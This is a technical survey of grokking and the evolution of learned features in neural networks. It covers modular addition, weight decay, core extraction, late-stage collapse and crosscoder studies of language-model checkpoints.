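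If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity over all inputs, the effective number of features is

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally active features give F = 4. Features that are rarely active, or only weakly so, count for less.

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to a network with 48 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 53 from 40 per cent of the table. Over 100 checkpoints, the effective number of features dropped sharply when the network generalised.

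They compared it with the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, for small ε,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

and λ is the local learning coefficient. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights. Each weight that can change freely without affecting the loss lowers λ by a half, so a low value indicates a simpler solution. In the experiment, the coefficient rose at first and then declined smoothly, without the sharp drop in the feature count.

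The two measures had a correlation of 0.908 across checkpoints. This is weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because the experiment used a single starting point and any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. The difference in shape between their curves is more informative, and suggests that the hidden activations reorganised quickly while the solution as a whole became simpler gradually.

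The drop doesn't prove that any feature disappeared. If one of four equally active features becomes seven times as active and the others don't change, F falls from 4 to about 2.6. A frequency's share of the weights can likewise fall only because another frequency grew.

The absolute count is also unreliable. A larger autoencoder can split one feature into several, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only counts from identical set-ups. The features for addition are circles, but a sparse autoencoder represents each feature as a single direction, so it may need several directions to cover one circle. The count can't show whether the lost activity belonged to memorised answers or to general features. It also can't show that weight decay caused the drop, since the experiment used only one level of decay.

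### Moving among solutions that already fit

Weight decay acts on individual weights rather than on the whole circuits that efficiency compares. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, and Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, separately proved what very weak weight decay does to a network that has already fitted its data. Training first reaches one of the many weight settings that fit equally well, much as it would without weight decay. It then moves through other zero-loss solutions, always in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. This second phase begins after a time of about 1/λ, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay.

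Musat illustrates this with a model that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model's output is

$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example. Starting from (−1, 1), training quickly reaches about (0, 2). This solution doubles the second number, whatever the first number is, and its squared norm is 4. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights towards (1, 1), which has a squared norm of 2 and adds correctly. For the inputs 3 and 5, the output changes from 10 to 8. The training loss stays close to zero throughout the second phase.

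In an experiment by Boursier and colleagues, the same movement pruned components. They built a 20 × 20 table from three patterns, hid half of the entries, and trained a model that could use up to ten patterns. The model first fitted the visible entries with large amounts of all ten. Then seven of them decayed towards zero, and the sizes of the other three approached the true values. Because the model multiplies two matrices, the lowest possible penalty is proportional to the sum of the patterns' sizes. This linear trade-off, also present in the example with efficiencies of 2 and 1, explains why unneeded patterns can shrink all the way to zero.

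Musat also applied the idea to addition modulo 37. The simulation recalculated the readout at every step to fit the training pairs exactly, and changed the encoder only to reduce the total weight norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100 per cent after about 2,000, as the numbers formed circles in the embedding. The encoder improved because better hidden activations allowed a smaller readout to produce the same answers. This explanation also relies on efficiency, but it doesn't require dividing the network into two circuits.

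A smaller norm doesn't guarantee better generalisation, as ungrokking shows, and Boursier and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover test loss. Neither proof covers the cross-entropy loss used in most grokking experiments. Musat assumes squared error, while Boursier and colleagues allow other losses but assume that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. Once a network fits its training set, its cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as its weights grow without bound, so there is no set of zero-loss solutions for the weights to move through.

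Weight decay can be too strong for a network to keep fitting its training data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 training runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and levels of weight decay. Some networks fitted the training set and later stopped fitting it. The paper's example of this had about ten times as much weight decay as its example of grokking, though the two runs also had different learning rates.

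### Grokking without weight decay

Some networks grok without weight decay, including the division network of Power and colleagues, so grokking doesn't always depend on weight decay removing memorisation. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports delayed generalisation on modular arithmetic without weight decay, while the weight norm grew continuously, and concludes that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is necessary. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports results for very small networks trained on addition modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20 per cent of runs grokked, compared with 90 per cent at a weight decay of 0.1 and none at a weight decay of 1.

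Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking without weight decay is possible in classification but not in regression, where a network predicts a number. However, Kumar and colleagues' main example was a regression task in which the network grokked without weight decay.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why weight decay often seems necessary for grokking. After fitting the training set, a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each logit's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer's logit leads the others by about 17, the other exponentials are too small to change that sum. The loss then becomes exactly zero, and the part of the training signal that comes from the correct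 answer vanishes. On smaller training sets, this can happen before the network has generalised at all.

Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked common test tasks, including addition modulo 113 and sparse parity, without regularisation, and their weight norms rose substantially. On addition, a few frequencies again dominated the output weights, so sparse Fourier features can form without a cleanup phase driven by weight decay. The researchers call this evidence superficial because they looked only at the weights.

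Removing the part of each update that only scales up the existing weights let networks generalise with almost no delay, even without weight decay. But this method also limits the growth of the weight norm, so the result doesn't show that the norm is irrelevant.

These results suggest that weight decay also helps general features form, by keeping the logits small and so preserving the error signal those features need, much as in Tian's theory. When Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay, memorisation remained and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the generalising circuit didn't form.

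Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why generalisation usually takes longer with less weight decay but can still happen without any. If the weights keep growing, the generalising circuit can outgrow the early memorising circuit without shrinking it, so the memorising circuit would be superseded but remain in the network.

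A network can also generalise without removing what it has memorised. Doshi and colleagues found this in networks they trained without weight decay on data that included some wrong answers.

The effect of a given amount of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that stronger weight decay tended to speed up grokking with AdamW and Muon, but it found no clear trend with Adam. Adam adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales the sum, so the result depends mainly on the ratio of decay to gradient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* multiplied both by the same factor and got essentially the same circuit as before.

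### Memorised answers and partial general features

A larger training set makes weight decay more likely to remove memorised answers. It doesn't have this effect on early features that are general but can't solve the task alone, such as parity in S5. Storing more answers takes larger weights, whereas computing parity takes weights of the same size however many examples there are.

The efficiency theorem also doesn't apply to parity. It compares circuits that produce the same logits on the training set, and parity alone can identify at most about one answer in 60. Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on there being no intermediate circuits between memorisation and full generalisation.

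Once the standard irrep solves the task, parity can survive only if it still lowers the training loss by enough to offset the weight decay penalty on its weights. It evidently did in Chughtai and colleagues' main S5 network, since deleting it raised the loss several hundredfold. In the smaller networks that lost parity late in training, the neurons that had represented it may have become more useful for another irrep. Switching off weight decay just before parity disappears would show whether weight decay was responsible.

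Weight decay can also remove components that are neither memorised nor incomplete. When a network learns addition modulo a prime, each frequency that disappears can distinguish all the numbers by itself, but weight decay prunes it after other frequencies have become dominant.

A network sometimes loses a component but keeps the general property that component had. Early in training on addition, a network may give a + b and b + a the same answer before it can add. Varma and colleagues call this commutative memorisation, since one stored answer is used for both orders. Weight decay can remove the stored answers, but the final network still treats the two orders alike because it adds angles, and their sum doesn't depend on their order.

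Doshi and colleagues' ablations on those addition networks can separate components that memorise answers from those that hold general features, because a network can reproduce a randomly chosen wrong answer only by memorising it. Repeating the test on S5 at several checkpoints could show whether the neurons that disappear during the delay held memorised answers or features such as parity.

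## What happens to the representation after generalisation

Weight decay keeps shrinking a network's weights after the network has generalised. The representation can still change a great deal, even if test accuracy is perfect and training loss is close to zero. In one group of addition networks, the solution later occupied more than three times as many dimensions as it did when the networks first generalised.

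### Extracting a core

Restricted loss is a poor tool for following such changes because researchers have to choose the key frequencies beforehand. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) introduced Algorithmic Core Extraction, which doesn't require this choice. The method searches for directions in a layer's activations that both vary between inputs and affect the model's answers.

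It begins by recording the layer's activations for N inputs and subtracting their average, which gives a matrix H with one row per input. For each input, it then computes a Jacobian, a table of how much each logit changes when each activation changes slightly. Stacking these tables gives a second matrix, J. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate patterns ordered by strength, is applied to the product of the two:

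$$HJ^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Multiplying Hᵀ by the first r columns of U turns the r strongest patterns into directions in activation space. The core is the subspace these directions span.

Suppose a layer has three independent directions. The activations vary by 10, 3 and 0.1 along them, and the logits respond to them with strengths of 0.01, 2 and 5. The products are 0.1, 6 and 0.5, so the method ranks the second direction first. Ranking by variation alone would put the first direction on top, even though it hardly affects the answers.

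Two ablations then test whether the network relies on the core. The first replaces the activations h with Ph, where P is the matrix that projects h onto the core. This keeps only the core, which is sufficient if accuracy stays high. The second replaces h with h − Ph, which removes the core, and the core is necessary if accuracy falls to near chance. Both ablations test the whole subspace, so a necessary core can still contain dimensions that the network could do without.

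### Growth from 15 dimensions to 50

Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on half of the table for addition modulo 53, using weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the activations at each step. Epoch 800 was the first checkpoint at which all three had perfect test accuracy. Before the models generalised, the subspaces extracted from them were neither sufficient nor necessary. As test accuracy rose, a compact core formed that was both sufficient and necessary.

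At epoch 2,000, keeping the 10 strongest directions was enough to preserve accuracy, but 18 had to be removed to reduce it to near chance. When the directions were kept in random order, it took an average of 44 to preserve accuracy, so ordering them by strength does pick out the important ones.

By epoch 20,000 the core had grown from about 15 dimensions to about 50. Schiffman also copied the networks at epoch 900 and switched off weight decay in the copies, and their cores stayed compact. The growth therefore depends on weight decay, but the comparison doesn't show how weight decay produces it. With almost no loss and no weight decay, little was left to move the copies' weights. Dropout remained on in both versions, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it may still be necessary for the growth because it favours storing the same information in several places.

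To find out what the cores contained, Schiffman averaged the core activations for each answer and fitted a linear map from the average for answer c to that for c + 1. If the answers lie on circles, this map consists of rotations, one for each frequency. When the networks generalised, the map's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, as those of rotations do, which revealed the circular structure even though the fit did not assume any frequencies.

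By the end of training, the map contained nearly all of the 26 possible rotations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the count mostly reflects the size of the core. The 53 averages sum to zero, so they span at most 52 dimensions. If they span all 52, a linear map from each average to the next always exists and always contains all 26 rotations, whatever the network computes.

The measured core size is approximate. With 53 possible answers and a linear readout, at most 53 directions can have any strength, yet 30 per cent of the measurements after epoch 7,000 gave a larger core. The ablations are better evidence that the network had spread its computation.

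### Why the smallest weights might use every frequency

Schiffman's explanation is that weight decay, once the training loss is negligible, pushes the network towards the smallest weights that still give correct answers. Let α_k be the amplitude of frequency k, and let

$$\psi_k = 1-\cos\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

be the amount that one unit of this amplitude adds to the correct answer's lead. If the frequencies use separate parts of the weights, the squared weight norm is roughly the sum of the squared amplitudes. For a required lead of δ, the problem is

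$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k \alpha_k\psi_k \ge \delta$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead can't exceed ‖α‖‖ψ‖, so ‖α‖ must be at least δ/‖ψ‖. The network reaches this minimum only when the amplitudes are proportional to ψ:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\delta}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Since every ψ_k is positive, every frequency is active.

The earlier example, with efficiencies of 2 and 1 and a required logit of 10, illustrates this when each feature's logit is proportional to its amplitude. Amplitudes of 4 and 2 produce the required logit, because 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and give a penalty of 4² + 2² = 20. The more efficient feature alone would need an amplitude of 5, giving a penalty of 25. Reducing its amplitude from 5 to 4 lowers the penalty by 9, while replacing the lost logit with the other feature adds only 4. Using a small amount of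 an unused feature always adds little to the penalty, so the best solution uses both.

The theory of circuit efficiency leads to the opposite result because it assumes that logits grow at least as fast as the square of the weights. If they grow with the square, each unit of squared norm adds the same amount to the logit, however large the feature already is, so putting all of the norm into the more efficient feature produces a given logit with the least total squared norm.

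Schiffman assumes the linear relation, which is plausible if strengthening a frequency changes only one layer. But a frequency normally passes through the embedding, the middle layers and the readout. If all of these have to grow together, the logits grow faster than linearly, which favours concentrating on fewer frequencies. Schiffman also notes that spreading across frequencies has less advantage when features share weights.

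The derivation also considers only one wrong answer, the number next to the correct one. With the amplitudes it gives, the correct answer's lead over most other wrong answers is only two-thirds as large. If the network must have the same lead over every wrong answer, the norm is smallest when every frequency has the same amplitude, so the conclusion still holds.

The need to beat every wrong answer favours using all the frequencies, even without the linear assumption. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* proves this for networks whose neurons square their input. Among such networks of a given size, the one that gives the correct answer the largest lead over the closest wrong answer has at least one neuron for every frequency. The proof measures size by adding the cubes of the neurons' norms. Each neuron's effect on the logits is also cubic in its weights, so this measure alone favours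 neither spreading the weight over many neurons nor concentrating it in a few. Ordinary weight decay penalises squares instead, so in these networks a few strong neurons incur a smaller penalty than many weak ones for the same effect on the logits.

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the proof to sums of more than two numbers. In its experiment, a network with 2,944 neurons learned to add four numbers modulo 47. Nearly every neuron in the trained network used just one frequency, and together the neurons covered all the frequencies.

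*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* found that weight decay made the frequencies within individual neurons sparser during grokking. This is compatible with core growth, because a network of single-frequency neurons can still use every frequency. However, the transformer that 575-lab tracked on addition modulo 113 kept the same four frequencies from epoch 15,000 to epoch 40,000, so longer training does not always cause core growth. Schiffman's networks differed in depth, dropout and batch size, all of which may affect whether the core grows.

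### Does redundancy shorten the delay?

Schiffman uses the same argument to predict the length of the delay before generalisation. If weight decay spreads the solution over all available frequencies, each one adds to the correct answer's lead, and more frequencies should produce the required lead sooner. The predicted delay is

$$\tau = -\Omega\,\log\!\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{crit}}}{p}\right)$$

where Ω is inversely proportional to the weight decay and p_crit is the modulus below which the network never groks. Schiffman fitted both constants to runs with seven moduli from 31 to 101, with 12 starting points for each. The fitted p_crit was about 21, and the formula gives a delay of roughly 4,300 steps for modulus 31 and 900 for modulus 101. Networks trained with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 failed to grok within 50,000 steps.

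A larger modulus also means a larger training set. As a control, Schiffman trained networks on several separate copies of the table for modulus 31, or gave each number two or three interchangeable names. The delays stayed within 34 per cent of the prediction for modulus 31, so the number of examples alone doesn't explain the trend.

The control doesn't exclude an explanation based on Tian's sample-size theorem, which predicts that a larger modulus needs a smaller share of the table for training. Schiffman always trained on half of the table, which leaves more data to spare at modulus 101 than at 31, and may be too little at 17. Extra copies and extra names don't change this, because the underlying modulus remains 31. Varying the training share separately for each modulus would help to distinguish the two explanations.

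### More expressive or only redundant?

Since 53 is prime, a single frequency already distinguishes all the numbers, so the larger core is no more expressive than the compact one. On S5, by contrast, the change from the sign irrep to the standard irrep does make the representation more expressive.

The ablations also suggest redundancy. As training continued, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, while the number that had to be removed to destroy performance rose sharply. A network with spare copies of a computation should behave this way, because one copy is enough to answer correctly and all of them must be removed before the network fails. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so the 10 sufficient dimensions at epoch 2,000 can hold five frequencies, while all 26 frequencies would need 52 dimensions.

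Redundant frequencies can still be useful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that, for modulus n, about log n randomly chosen frequencies are enough to make the correct answer stand out. That is about four for modulus 53 and five for modulus 113, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five for modulus 113. In the paper's trained networks, the correct answer's average lead grew with the number of frequencies. Schiffman judged sufficiency by accuracy, and more of the core might matter if it were judged by loss.

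### The same information in a harder form

Weight decay can also make a feature harder to read without removing it. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained transformers to report how deeply nested each position is in a string of balanced brackets. After a network had grokked, Xu continued its training with four levels of weight decay and fitted a linear probe to predict the depth from its hidden activations:

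| Weight decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Variation in depth explained by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 89.8% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 70.9% |

A probe with one hidden layer explained about 99 per cent of the variation in every case. The network still encoded depth, but stronger weight decay made it harder to predict with a linear probe. Someone who tracked the network with only the linear probe would wrongly conclude that the feature was fading. The network's answers needn't be less accurate, because choosing among 13 possible depths doesn't require placing them in order along a straight line.

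### When test accuracy falls again

Generalisation doesn't always last. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained two networks far beyond the point where they generalised, and test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike ungrokking, it happened without a reduction in the training set.

One network learned to classify MNIST digits from 1,000 images, starting from weights eight times their usual size and without weight decay. Its test accuracy peaked near step 1,000,000 and had fallen to about 50 per cent by step 10,000,000. The other was a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, whose average test accuracy fell from a peak of 97 per cent to 68 per cent. These accuracies are still well above chance, which is 10 per cent for digits and below 1 per cent for addition, although the paper describes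 the decline as a collapse to chance. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) later reported a similar decline in a GPT-2-style transformer that combined pairs of invented facts.

Their main warning sign comes from shuffling the entries of each weight matrix W and computing the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows. If the entries are independent random numbers with variance σ², and the matrix has Q times as many rows as columns, the eigenvalues should stay below about

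$$\lambda_+ = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2$$

Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue clearly above this limit a correlation trap. Their other sign is an exponent, α, which describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare in the unshuffled matrix. A low α means a few patterns are very strong.

| | Before generalising | Generalised | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
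| Digits with weight decay, traps in first layer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Addition, average traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Digits, average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Addition, average α | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

After the fall, α was lower than before in the digit network, but in the addition network it had returned almost to its level before generalisation. Only the traps distinguish the collapsed networks from the others on both tasks. Some traps can also be present at the peak. In another set of digit checkpoints, the three layers together had 2.3 traps on average while the network generalised and 34 after the fall. With weight decay, the digit network had fewer traps and lost much less accuracy.

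The traps show that some individual weights have become extreme. Despite their name, they carry no information about how the weights are arranged, since shuffling destroys the arrangement. The earlier paper proves that a single large enough weight can produce a trap, and after the fall the digit network's first layer contained a weight of −14.8. The largest weights are only part of the cause, because setting the 38 largest to zero reduced the number of traps from 38 to 23.

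To test whether traps do harm, Prakash and Martin deleted the outlying patterns from the shuffled matrices and then reversed the shuffle. Repeating this during 3,000 more epochs of training raised the digit network's test accuracy from 50.3 to 64.5 per cent, while training without it left accuracy at 50.8 per cent. Changing the largest weights by the same total amount raised accuracy to 58.9 per cent, so more than half of the benefit may come from trimming extreme weights. When they removed traps one at a time, they found that some were harmful, some useful and some irrelevant.

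### What the collapsed networks still contain

The strongest pattern in the digit network's first layer also changed. Displayed as an image, it looked like noise before generalisation, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and a digit, roughly an 8, after accuracy fell. The weights of some individual neurons also came to resemble digits. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had memorised particular examples. The 8-like pattern doesn't directly explain the errors, because the network mostly answered 5 on scrambled images and random inputs.

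In the addition network, the same three frequencies were the strongest in the embedding throughout. Their combined share was 28 per cent before generalisation, 89 per cent at the peak and 12 per cent after the collapse. Prakash and Martin describe the collapse as catastrophic forgetting, meaning the network lost what it had learned.

Their measurements of the logits, however, suggest that the adding circuit survived and even grew, while other components grew enough to overturn its answer on many pairs. They grouped the logits by each candidate's distance from the correct answer and averaged each group over all input pairs. In the collapsed network, the correct answer still had the highest average, and the squared strength of the leading frequency was about 48 times its value at the peak. Keeping only the three frequencies in the logits would test this explanation. If test accuracy recovered,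 the general features would still be present but outweighed by the other components.

These results complicate Schiffman's suggestion to reduce weight decay soon after generalisation so that the solution stays compact and easier to study. Schiffman's copies without weight decay remained stable for nearly 60,000 further steps, but the digit network's decline began after about a million steps, so a similar later decline can't be ruled out.

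### Networks that learned without a delay

*Grokking vs. Learning* found that a typical neuron ended up with the sine and cosine of a single frequency, whether the network grokked on addition modulo 113 or learned it steadily. All the networks had one hidden layer and trained on 70 per cent of the addition table with the same regularisation. They differed only in the scale of their initial weights, with larger weights producing grokking.

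The groups differed in how many weights they needed to encode these features. The researchers set a growing fraction of each layer's smallest weights to zero and measured test accuracy. If a is the area under the resulting curve, the compressibility is

$$c = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

A network that stayed perfect until it had lost 80 per cent of its weights and then failed completely would have an area of 0.8 and a compressibility of 5.

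Among the steady learners, smaller initial weights gave more compressible networks but also a higher training loss. Among the networks that grokked, the initial scale made no clear difference. The most extreme steady learners could lose 95 per cent of their weights with a 5 per cent drop in accuracy, but they also had ten times as much weight decay, and their Fourier structure was breaking down. The steady learners' advantage in compressibility disappeared when the batch size rose from 64 to 200, so it isn't a general benefit of learning without a delay.

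In the networks that grokked, compressibility peaked just after test accuracy rose, at 67 per cent above its final level, then declined while the neurons' waves became purer. This resembles Schiffman's finding that cores are most compact soon after generalisation, although one measure counts weights and the other counts dimensions of the activations. Steady learners had a similar peak, 50 per cent above their final level, so the peak doesn't require grokking.

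The comparison suggests that the path of training has little effect on the kind of feature a network learns for addition, but more on how the network encodes it. It can't show that the delay itself causes the difference, because the researchers produced the delay by changing the initial weights. Among the networks that grokked, compressibility didn't fall as the initial scale rose, so a longer delay evidently doesn't make the encoding steadily less compact.

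Different starting weights can also change the encoding when there is no grokking. Schiffman trained three small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences that follow a simple random rule. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. The cores lay almost at right angles to one another, as unrelated subspaces of that size usually do, but they held nearly the same information. Projecting one network's activations onto another's core would miss most of that information, so researchers comparing training paths have to align the representations before concluding that a feature has disappeared.

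## Evidence from images, spin systems and language models

Nobody knows in advance what features a network trained on images or text should contain, so researchers have no key frequencies or irreps to look for in its checkpoints. Instead, they count active directions or neurons, or train a second network to find the features. In the image and spin experiments, the networks generalise some time after they fit the training data. The language models had ordinary training, in which features can appear and disappear without such a delay. The language-model results can therefore show whether later features replace early ones, but they can't explain grokking.

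### Deep networks that improve twice

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers to classify MNIST digits. Each layer had 400 neurons, and the initial weights were eight times their usual size. With 5,000 training images, both training and test accuracy rose later in the deeper networks. With 7,000, the 4-layer network generalised without a noticeable delay, but test accuracy in the 8- and 12-layer networks rose sharply twice.

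The researchers tracked each layer's feature rank, the number of independent directions in which its activations vary by more than a small tolerance, over 100,000 training steps. In the 12-layer network trained on 7,000 images, the ranks fell from the start, began to rise when test accuracy first rose, and fell again during the second rise in accuracy. The weight norm was much less informative because it declined along nearly the same path for training sets of different sizes, even though the networks generalised differently.

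This pattern would fit an early set of features that partly generalises and a later set that replaces it. But the rank is only the number of directions and doesn't identify them. It could also rise because new features join the old ones, then fall because weight decay removes what remains of memorisation. The tolerance is also relative, so a direction can drop out of the count just because the strongest one has grown.

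Linear probes on every layer improved along with test accuracy, so the hidden activations were becoming more useful. Some of this improvement may have been recovery from an earlier decline, since Chou and colleagues found that large initial weights and few images can make the representation worse during the delay before generalisation. Fan and colleagues therefore show that the representation reorganises, but not whether later features replace earlier ones or are added to them.

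### Neurons that fall silent in a spin system

The Ising model is a simple model of magnetism in which each spin on a grid is +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when more neighbouring spins agree. In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network with four hidden layers of 48 neurons to sort 8 × 8 grids into four energy classes. Although the energy formula is simple, we can't tell from it how a trained network estimates the energy.

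With 4,000 training grids and initial weights seven times the usual size, test accuracy stayed near 55 per cent while the network overfitted and later reached about 83 per cent. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed at 55 per cent throughout. Hutchison and Yevick compared the weights at four checkpoints. Between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, as the network grokked, many neurons became inactive and many weights shrank below 0.01. The deepest layers had the highest fraction of these small weights. The structure changed only slightly afterwards.

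They argue that a dense network has too many paths through which an unfamiliar grid can lead to a wrong answer, and that pruning removes them. However, their dropout experiments suggest that pruning isn't necessary. When dropout randomly disabled just over 5 per cent of the neurons at each step, training and test accuracy rose together, while the number of significant neurons stayed roughly constant.

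The overfitted network's 55 per cent accuracy is more than twice the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four equally common classes, so it must already have learned something general, although the researchers describe its predictions as meaningless. Its memorised answers were little help even on near copies of the training grids. When the researchers flipped two spins in each training grid, about 80 per cent of the grids stayed in the same class, so recalling the original answers would have scored about 80 per cent, but the network scored 55 per cent.

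The experiment shows pruning, but not what happened to the features behind the early 55 per cent. Ablating the same neurons at epoch 10,000 and at the end would show whether the network had discarded those features or built on them.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder, which Bereska and colleagues used to count features, can also find features in a language model. But separate autoencoders for each checkpoint produce separate lists, with no guarantee that feature 500 in one list corresponds to anything in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for all the checkpoints:

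$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W^{\theta}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b^{\theta}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here a^θ(x) is checkpoint θ's activations for a piece of text x. The crosscoder combines the activations from every checkpoint into a single list of feature strengths, f(x), and reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from that list using a separate decoder for each checkpoint.

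Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the product of each feature's strength and the length of its decoder vector. If a feature is missing from a checkpoint, a long decoder vector for that checkpoint increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks the vector. Its length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

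*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. Some features were present in the random starting weights. These dropped and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often each word occurs and which words tend to follow which.

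Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Because 11 of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that appears at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21, or 66 per cent. A lifetime above 60 per cent therefore means that such a feature lasted through almost all of the remaining checkpoints. Training mostly added these features without later replacing them.

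More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. An AI model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for specific types of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most features that help continue a repeated sequence formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

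Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature in the smaller model contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or the ends of such phrases. Three of the phrase features each made the largest contribution in turn. A feature can therefore stop being the largest contributor to a task while remaining in the model.

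The length of a decoder vector also doesn't show whether a feature keeps the same form. Around step 1,000, most features rotated almost 90 degrees from their earlier directions, so a probe fitted to the old direction would no longer have detected them.

### From word pieces to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked specifically for changes in which features a model relies on. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, choosing four checkpoints from each of three language models with about a billion weights: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. This is the feature's indirect effect, IE. Its relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

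$$\text{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The sum covers the checkpoints in the comparison, so a feature's scores add up to 1. These are some of the scores for Pythia after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or word pieces, of training:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
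| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

This score compares a feature only with itself, unlike a frequency's share of the weights, which also depends on the other frequencies. The effect of the "-ans" detector itself therefore fell, to about 28 per cent of its earlier size. The feature for "man" almost stopped mattering and then became important again. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not have shown this.

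Accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable, but the important features kept changing. Overall, detectors for particular word pieces lost influence while detectors for grammatical classes gained it. In the multilingual model BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language, while later ones worked across several. These results are the best evidence in language models that later features replace early ones.

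The study by Bayazit and colleagues has some weaknesses. Features selected for their large effect at one checkpoint will tend to have smaller effects at others, even if nothing systematically replaces them. The researchers also approximated the ablations with gradients and labelled the features by hand, and they acknowledge that the labelling is partly subjective.

The timing helps reconcile these results with the long lifetimes that Ge and colleagues found. Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens comes from around step 500. This is before the reorganisation at step 1,000, and features from that period are the most likely to fade.

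The change also differs from the one in S5, because a plural-noun detector groups many words that an "-ans" detector would separate. The later feature is more useful for grammar because it is more abstract, not because it is more expressive.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Language models can also change which parts carry out a computation. Transformers use attention heads to move information from one position in the text to another. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B over 40 checkpoints and the final model. They had the model complete factual statements such as "Canada has the capital city of", then traced back from each answer to find the heads that contributed to it.

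The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. General heads, which contributed across whole sentences, had a 95 per cent probability of keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next. For heads that contributed only to particular answers, the probability was 48 per cent, and another 29 per cent became inactive.

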